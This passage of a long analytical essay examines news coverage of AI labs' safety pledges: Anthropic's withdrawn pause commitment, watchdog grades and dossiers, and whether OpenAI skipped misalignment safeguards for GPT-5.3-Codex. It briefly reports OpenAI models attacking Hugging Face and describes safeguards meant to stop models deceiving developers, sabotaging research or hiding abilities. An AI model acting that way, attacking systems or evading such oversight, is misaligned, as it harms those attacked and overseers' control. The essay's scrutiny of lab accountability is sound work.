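TIME also spoke to Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, who had read an early draft. Painter found the change understandable but took it as a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. He also worried that without a fixed line that triggers a halt, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic had thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, in the 2023 policy for "substantial advice and collaboration". Painter was therefore well placed to comment, but he was also judging the replacement of something his own organisation had helped to design.

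TIME summarised the 2023 promise as a commitment never to train an AI system unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The 2023 text supports most of this, because Anthropic promised to put the security measures for a dangerous model in place before training it. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic described its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which is very close to TIME's version.

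But "never" and "guarantee" are too strong. The 2023 policy included the emergency exception and a procedure for changing the rules with the board's approval. It required particular safeguards and tests but no guarantee that they would work, and Anthropic acknowledged that positive evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". TIME was right to call the pledge central, because Anthropic had given it the same prominence in its statement to the British government.

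### A dropped promise or an honest correction?

Many headlines presented the change as Anthropic dropping a promise because of competition, and the company's own explanation supports this. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, before they had forced it to choose.

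Anthropic's defence was that it had made a promise it could not keep, and that it was better to admit this early. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
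- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might not be able to provide the safeguards for later levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, because a company that did so could have technically kept its promise, and reporters would have found the retreat much harder to notice.

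Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought the old pledge had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused, and concluded that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments no one will follow. But they wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and thought the change made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

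The critics' most damaging point was that many people had understood the pledge as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. This weakens the defence that Anthropic was being honest. The company was open in February 2026, but for more than a year before that it had benefited from a reputation for having made a firm promise, while a footnote allowed it to back out.

These interpretations are compatible. Anthropic dropped a promise because of competition, and it did so openly. Some coverage reported both facts. PC Gamer's headline was scornful, but the article explained the new roadmaps and reports and quoted Anthropic's case for them. Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, for Futurism, had "Mask Off" above a headline that described the pledge as "Supposedly the Whole Point of the Company". Beneath the headline was the question of why Anthropic should slow down while competitors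 were "blazing ahead". Readers couldn't learn from these three lines that Anthropic had offered any other reason or put anything in the pledge's place. Anthropic was also about two years old when it made the pledge, so the pledge can't have been the whole point of the company.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described the old policy to the press in similarly strong terms, saying that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". The policy's text promised only a pause until safeguards caught up.

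TIME's "drops" was more accurate than "breaks" would have been. Nobody had shown that Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But the timing made the revision more valuable to Anthropic. If a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. It had not abandoned the subject, since it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

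Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks and make no exception for when competitors are careless. Rewriting its own policy did not withdraw Anthropic from that promise, so a reporter could reasonably ask the company how it reconciles the new policy with the promise.

### Four more versions, and a delay

By July 2026, Anthropic had made four more, smaller revisions to the policy, which strengthened it in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, it made clear that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In July, it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

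Anthropic also changed its definition of highly automated AI research in both April and July. According to the change log in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady because other factors were slowing it down. The change matters because, under version 3.0, the same measure determined when Anthropic had to arrange an outside review and when its promises to delay applied.

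Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for the April and May versions, but not for version 3.0, which was the most important. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a marked-up copy would not have helped much, but without one, reporters had to do more work on it than on the other versions.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". As in the old pledge, the reasoning was to hold back training until the safeguards were ready, but this time Anthropic had no obligation to wait and could choose both the standard and the length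 of the delay.

The coverage concentrated on the delay and on Amodei's call for regulation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, put both in its headline, as did a TechCrunch story that Slashdot shared under the title *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), might suggest that Anthropic had found something wrong, but the article made clear that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presented the news as a business story, with a headline about Anthropic's rising share price and a summary that mentioned growing criticism from the AI safety community. None of these headlines or opening lines mentioned that Anthropic had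 withdrawn a promise to pause in such circumstances nine months earlier.

That context would have embarrassed Anthropic, but it would also have helped readers understand Amodei's proposal. Ortutay reported that he wanted AI development slowed by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. He was proposing for every company a rule much like the one Anthropic had once set for itself. This fits the argument in version 3.0 that such a rule works only if everyone has to follow it.

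The delay raises a question about Kaplan's argument, because Anthropic was holding back while its competitors carried on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors evidently did not mind, since the shares rose. This suggests that a lab can withstand a short pause, but the share price doesn't measure how far Anthropic fell behind its rivals, or indicate whether it would accept a pause with no end date, as the 2023 policy could have required.

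## How much of the coverage rests on watchdog trackers and dossiers?

Most reporters don't have time to follow one lab's safety policy through several rewrites, such as Anthropic's. Some outside groups do this and publish the results. A watchdog tracker is a public record of what labs have promised and what they have done, while a dossier gathers existing evidence about one company.

No one has counted how many news stories depend on watchdog trackers and dossiers, but the biggest stories did not depend on them. Reporters learned about the Superalignment team's missing compute, OpenAI's exit agreements and its rushed safety tests from insiders and leaked documents. Watchdogs have contributed more to stories that start from public documents, such as those about a deleted promise or a missing safety framework, and the grades they give labs also make news.

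### Tracking what labs publish

The Midas Project, the nonprofit that spotted the gap on Anthropic's commitments page, also watches for missed deadlines. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework. A reporter can confirm findings like these in minutes without having to trust the group.

The group's tracker for the Seoul commitments involves more judgement. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the 16 original signatories had "failed to live up to every component of the promise", and named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among them. The phrase could mean that they had kept no part of the promise or that they had missed at least one part. Only the second reading fits Meta, which had published a framework by then and appears on METR's list of companies with one,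 but a hurried reader could easily take the first. The tracker also reached an official audience through *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated. He listed actions that labs could take to improve safety and gave each lab a percentage score on them. In Stein-Perlman's copy of the site, no lab scored above 5 per cent for preparing to protect its models from the most capable hacking organisations. That score measured preparation for a future in which AI greatly speeds up research, so a low one doesn't mean that labs leave their models unprotected today.

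Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its scores reflect the labs as they were more than a year ago.

### Two ways to grade a lab

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known safety grades for AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, research, news reports and a survey of the companies.

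Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The table compares the results with those in FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
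| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Letter grades can make a small change look newsworthy. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to take it below the 2.3 cutoff. FLI had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and on major safety incidents, and either change could account for a difference that small. Rankings can mislead in the same way. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and DeepSeek only from seventh to eighth, but DeepSeek lost slightly more points.

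The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but reviewers also have less to give credit for when a company doesn't answer. FLI acknowledged that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. FLI organised that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with one of FLI's campaigns.

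Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite choices in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports.

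OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The audit measured what companies had disclosed, and the scorers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. OpenAI could therefore come first in a year when reporters were accusing it of breaking promises. A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

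One result is relevant to the stories about closed teams. Only Google and Inflection, not OpenAI, had published enough to show that they were empowering their trust and safety teams.

Companies scored lowest in the audit on the security of model weights, but Wang and colleagues gave the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in the main text. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three requirements, and none met all three. Even if the remaining two companies had also met two requirements, the average would have been below 21 per cent.

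MIT Technology Review had already tried something similar for the first anniversary of the commitments, when it asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. Wang and colleagues, who had far more material, largely agreed with the magazine's conclusions. Their audit was done only once and stops at 2024. FLI still maintains its index, and SaferAI, a research nonprofit, still rates safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026.

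### From a grade to a news story

The main claim in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) came from FLI, whose reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The story's grades and rankings also came from FLI.

Axios added a warning that FLI had long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shared its concerns. It also interviewed Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, who said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had taken part, but this shows only that they were willing to answer.

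The most useful addition was an objection from Mistral, which had come last. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. The company told Axios that FLI's approach penalised this, and that it was risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, and that is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral had promised at Seoul to do.

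However, Axios did not test the main claim by setting out the four companies' old and new promises side by side, so readers had to rely on FLI's reviewers for the finding in the headline.

Other outlets struggled to describe what the grades measure. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), in Fortune, said that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned "some of the worst grades possible" on "an existential safety index". Existential safety was one of six areas graded, and all three companies failed it, but their overall grades were Ds. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) more helpfully warned that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform.

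### What was new in The OpenAI Files?

On 18 June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025). The website has more than 50 pages and covers OpenAI's restructuring, Sam Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025).

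Most of the material was already public. The groups said they had drawn on more than 200 sources. The home page alone reproduces Vox's description of the exit agreements, Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products", and a 2023 Washington Post article on complaints that Altman was psychologically abusive. The Verge noted that it and other outlets had often reported such material in separate stories.

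The compilers' own analysis was new. They charted OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments, including those in companies whose business overlapped with OpenAI's, such as Helion Energy and Reddit. The Verge called these charts the groups' "best guess", so a reporter would need company filings or other records before stating the details as fact. The compilers also proposed reforms, such as keeping the limits on investors' profits.

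Johnston told The Verge that the dossier was "an archival project" and that readers could draw their own conclusions. His partners at The Tech Oversight Project had already stated theirs in a press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), in which executive director Sacha Haworth said Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and that OpenAI was "putting lives at risk". The dossier is best read as the case against OpenAI, put together by people who wanted regulators to act on it.

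Two days after the OpenAI Files were published, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the information had already appeared in the media. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune and declined to comment to The Verge.

Other coverage made the dossier sound more like a leak. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) reported that the dossier "compiles internal documents", though its compilers described the contents as "publicly documented concerns". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* called it an investigative report that "exposes" OpenAI's restructuring, which the company had announced itself. Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) gave readers a summary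 of the dossier that the Indian site had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, to write.

### How one report can look like several

When a dossier collects press reports and the press then covers the dossier, one piece of evidence can seem to have several independent sources. In May 2025 The Atlantic published Karen Hao's account of Ilya Sutskever saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". The OpenAI Files repeated the remark in June, and Fortune repeated it two days later. Fortune credited The Atlantic, so a careful reader could trace the quotation, but all three versions come from Hao's reporting.

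Allegations can also lose their qualifications when they are repeated. In June 2024 The New York Times wrote that insiders were exposing "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy" at OpenAI. The compilers reproduced that sentence, but they also used "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy" as a heading of their own, without "what they say". A reporter who cites the heading as the watchdogs' finding makes an accusation by a few insiders look like the result of an investigation.

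FLI's index can draw on news reports and then become the subject of further coverage. Its staff cited news reports about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei had said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. The review panel then criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and Axios covered the index's findings on military work. That coverage added the panel's opinion of the earlier reports but no new evidence about the strike.

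The ratings also overlap. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for one area, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another. Bad ratings from all three are therefore weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would be. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the press, but this let companies control the evidence.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

The groups behind The OpenAI Files wrote that they had received no money or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic or any other OpenAI competitor, but did not name their donors in that statement. Musk donated to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in its early years, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it far more in 2021. FLI also wrote the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

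OpenAI has suspected its rivals of supporting its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project replied that it had criticised Musk's management of xAI so harshly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Johnston, of The Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover his group because of news about the subpoena.

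OpenAI had a stronger complaint about money going to journalists. FLI helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as TIME, Bloomberg and The Verge. One of these reporters wrote the NBC story on OpenAI's legal threats, and the story mentioned FLI. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, reports that OpenAI complained privately and that NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

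Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the reporters. Tani found no example of a donor shaping a story, and noted that some of the reporters' work had been favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic. But FLI grades the labs, campaigns for limits on them and helps pay some of the journalists who cover them, so NBC should have told its readers about the connection before OpenAI complained.

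## What does it take to show that a lab broke a commitment?

Who pays a watchdog matters less when readers can check its accusations for themselves. To show that a lab broke a commitment, an accuser has to:

1. quote the promise in the version that applied at the time;
2. establish whom it bound;
3. work out when it fell due;
4. show what the company did;
5. answer the best defence the company could offer.

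Reporters who skip one of these steps can mislead readers, as many outlets did when they omitted "secured to date" from their accounts of OpenAI's compute pledge.

It is hard to show that a lab broke a promise when the wording demands so little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's safety framework demands and which it only encourages or allows. Their title states their conclusion. The framework uses words such as "require" and "halt", but OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the committee that oversees the framework.

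A promise also binds only the company that made it. xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so it could not break them by releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Critics had to rely on the Seoul commitments, which xAI did sign.

A company may have a better defence than the one it gives, so a reporter has to consider other defences too. For example, Jason Kwon claimed that OpenAI's compute pledge covered all its safety work. Even if a reporter rebutted that claim, most of the compute might not have been due until the fourth year.

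### Broken, revised or unresolved

A commitment is broken if the lab violated it while it was in force, revised if the lab changed or withdrew it before it applied, and unresolved if the commitment is too vague to judge or it is too early to tell.

| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Broken | The deadline passed, and METR listed Mistral among the signatories without one |
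| xAI: finish its safety framework by its own deadline | Broken | xAI chose the date and missed it |
| Anthropic: test models on the schedule in its 2023 policy | Broken | Anthropic disclosed that it finished one set of tests three days late |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Revised | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, and nobody has shown an earlier breach |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Revised | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 and announced new principles |
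| OpenAI: no military use of its models | Revised | OpenAI dropped the ban before announcing its deals with Anduril and the Pentagon |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of compute for superintelligence alignment | Unresolved | The wording fits several schedules, and the four years end in July 2027 |
| OpenAI: test major models before release | Unresolved | OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o3 quickly, but the promise sets no minimum time |
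| Google: publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unresolved | The report came 22 days after the model, but the White House text sets no deadline |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Unresolved | The wording favours the accusers, but OpenAI disputes its meaning and no authority is known to have ruled |

In all three "broken" cases the company missed a date, which is the least disputable part of a promise. The verdicts don't measure how much harm was done. Anthropic's late tests are a proven breach, but the delay probably made little difference. The Superalignment team's research was held back by a lack of compute, yet that may never count as a breach.

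"Revised" doesn't clear a company either, because people may have taken a job or supported a policy on the strength of the old promise.

### Which evidence counts for most?

The fourth step, showing what the company did, usually depends on people or records inside it. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds of evidence are:

1. Documents from the time, such as OpenAI's exit agreements. They preserve the exact words, though they rarely show what the people who signed them knew.
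2. Sworn testimony, such as Mira Murati's account of the safety review. Besides the risk of prosecution for lying, a witness faces questions from the other side's lawyers.
3. Named witnesses, such as Jan Leike on the shortage of compute. Readers can consider a named person's job, motives and record.
4. Several independent anonymous sources, such as the people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's budget.
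5. One anonymous source, such as the team member who first told TechCrunch about the refused requests.

This order is only a starting point. A vague statement under oath can be weaker evidence than a precise one from an anonymous engineer who ran the test. A statement is also stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as the Preparedness team's admission about the GPT-4o tests did.

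The Associated Press and The Washington Post normally want more than one anonymous source, so their minimum falls somewhere between the last two kinds. By that standard, TechCrunch's story about the team's compute needed more support, which Fortune supplied three days later. Fortune also told readers what its sources stood to lose, which NPR's editors ask about before they approve an unnamed source.

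The Associated Press doesn't accept opinions from unnamed people, so a strict editor there would also have cut the unnamed tester's word "reckless" from the Financial Times's story about shortened tests.

None of these rules guarantees that the sources are independent of one another. Reporters can check by asking each person how they know, and can tell readers the answer without naming anyone.

### How The New Yorker checked its investigation

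Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 article about Sam Altman used most of these kinds of evidence. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that he and Marantz spent 18 months on the article and interviewed well over 100 people. People were very wary of being quoted at first, but by the end many were speaking openly.

The reporters also obtained internal messages and the memos behind Altman's dismissal in 2023. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the case against Altman was an accumulation of small, detailed episodes. This was why the article had to be about 16,000 words long. He said the memos did not reveal one decisive act, though people in Silicon Valley had long wondered whether they did.

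Farrow said they spoke to Altman more than a dozen times during the final fact check. He left some material out after these conversations, either because Altman had made a good argument or because a detail might be sensational even if true. Readers can't judge those choices, and Farrow was describing his own work when he called the article "very fair and even generous".

The reporters printed Altman's and OpenAI's answers beside many of the claims. Some colleagues said Altman had claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office, and Altman answered that he had probably been joking. Other disagreements were more serious. Farrow told The Verge that a board member had apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, but that the record showed an abstention. OpenAI disputes this. If the reporters are right, anyone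 relying on the official record alone would be wrong about the vote.

Sometimes the best evidence was never written down. After Altman returned in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal, but it gave its findings only in oral briefings, and OpenAI published just an 800-word press release. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge said this was untrue, and Farrow said Altman might have been misinformed. A written report with a list of recipients would have shown whether the new members received the findings.

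The article draws on 100 interviews in total, but far fewer interviewees witnessed any one event. Four people described how much compute the Superalignment team received. The wider pattern makes it more believable that OpenAI's leaders treated the pledge lightly, but it can't show that they broke it.

### One Wall Street Journal report, many articles

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Anyone who searched for the news the next day would have found it in many places and could easily have concluded that many reporters had confirmed it.

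Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) traced the coverage to the Wall Street Journal. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt based their stories on the Journal's. Gizmodo, the Washington Examiner and The Independent published the researchers' names and credited the Journal for them. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site and had not been able to read the Journal's article, but its account is easy to check because the other outlets credited their source.

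Those eight outlets relied on two sources in total. OpenAI had confirmed the dismissals in a statement to the Journal, so that part of the story was well supported. The names came from the Journal's anonymous sources. TechCrunch told readers it had not confirmed the names, which was more useful than repeating them would have been.

The wording also changed as the story spread. Most outlets wrote that the researchers had allegedly shared information with a "third-party AI safety organization". In headlines, the Washington Examiner called it an "advocacy group" and The Independent called it a "firm". "Advocacy group" suggests that the researchers were helping campaigners and "firm" that they were helping a business, but no outlet had identified the organisation.

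Sinkewicz (2026) credited the Journal in the summary of the Fox Business story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* and ended the headline with the word "report". The page title shown in browsers also included "report", but it dropped "accused" and had OpenAI firing staff "over confidential information leak", so the leak looked like an established fact.

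An article adds evidence only if its reporter found something out independently. NPR added evidence the following week when it obtained an internal OpenAI memo, as did the three researchers when they published their own accounts. Readers can follow phrases such as "according to" and "first reported by" back to the original report and count its sources.

### Did OpenAI skip safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex?

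OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had posted that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring for attempts to use the model for hacking.

Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an accusation about a different kind of safeguard. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put in place the required protections against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

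The disputed clause is in a table in the framework. OpenAI wrote that it would "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI would have broken this promise if it let its own staff use the model widely without those safeguards, whether or not it sold the model to anyone.

OpenAI wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

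The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risk, in the column next to the safeguards. OpenAI describes the risk there as a model that could get around the company's controls and also had long-range autonomy, which could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards respond to the risk described beside them, so if the risk requires autonomy, the safeguards are required only for models that have it.

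But the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. The framework also covers long-range autonomy in a separate table. If a model has long-range autonomy and a High capability of any kind, the possible response in that table is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity clause would largely repeat that. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He also objected that OpenAI had not updated its plan before the release. If OpenAI had done so, the verdict would have been "revised".

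Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would have been necessary if the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the model had not shown this in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But in the system card it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and the other evidence was mixed:

- The model succeeded in 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
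- US government testers found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it a harder set of attacks with many stages, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI handled this uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It also could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

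There is less disagreement about what OpenAI did. The company already monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the model had acted. It conceded in the system card that this did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The admission is valuable because outsiders would have struggled to show that the monitoring was inadequate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

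The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the clause applied, and the wording favors the Midas Project. A public promise should mean what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, especially when the company that wrote it adopts a narrower reading only once it needs one. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, and the company published it without waiting to be challenged.

On the day it published the story, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI denied the allegation, and it moved the denial higher in the article.

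Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question. Fortune described the company's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under the law. It is unclear which document counted in February 2026. If it was not the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could have broken its public promise without breaking that requirement.

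The same safeguard came up again after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who pointed out that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer use its February defence, at least for these models. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy too.

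Experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, but noted that the threshold refers to attacks on unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. His doubt applies to only one of the two ways to reach the threshold. The other, carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal, has no severity requirement. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the standard.

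In February OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company said it was preparing another version. Clearer wording would help with future models but could not settle what the old clause required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the February allegation. At the time, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its opening paragraphs concern the July attack and later incidents and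 do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex, and its title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53.

The state also alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The records that would help settle the February dispute are probably internal. They would show how many employees used GPT-5.3-Codex and when, and what the Safety Advisory Group wrote about the clause before anyone outside the company questioned it.

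## Are different AI labs covered in the same way?

In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI and Google of not following their own safety frameworks. Fortune covered the accusation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex within five days of the model's release. The accusation about Google appeared in a newsletter article by the watchdog itself, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

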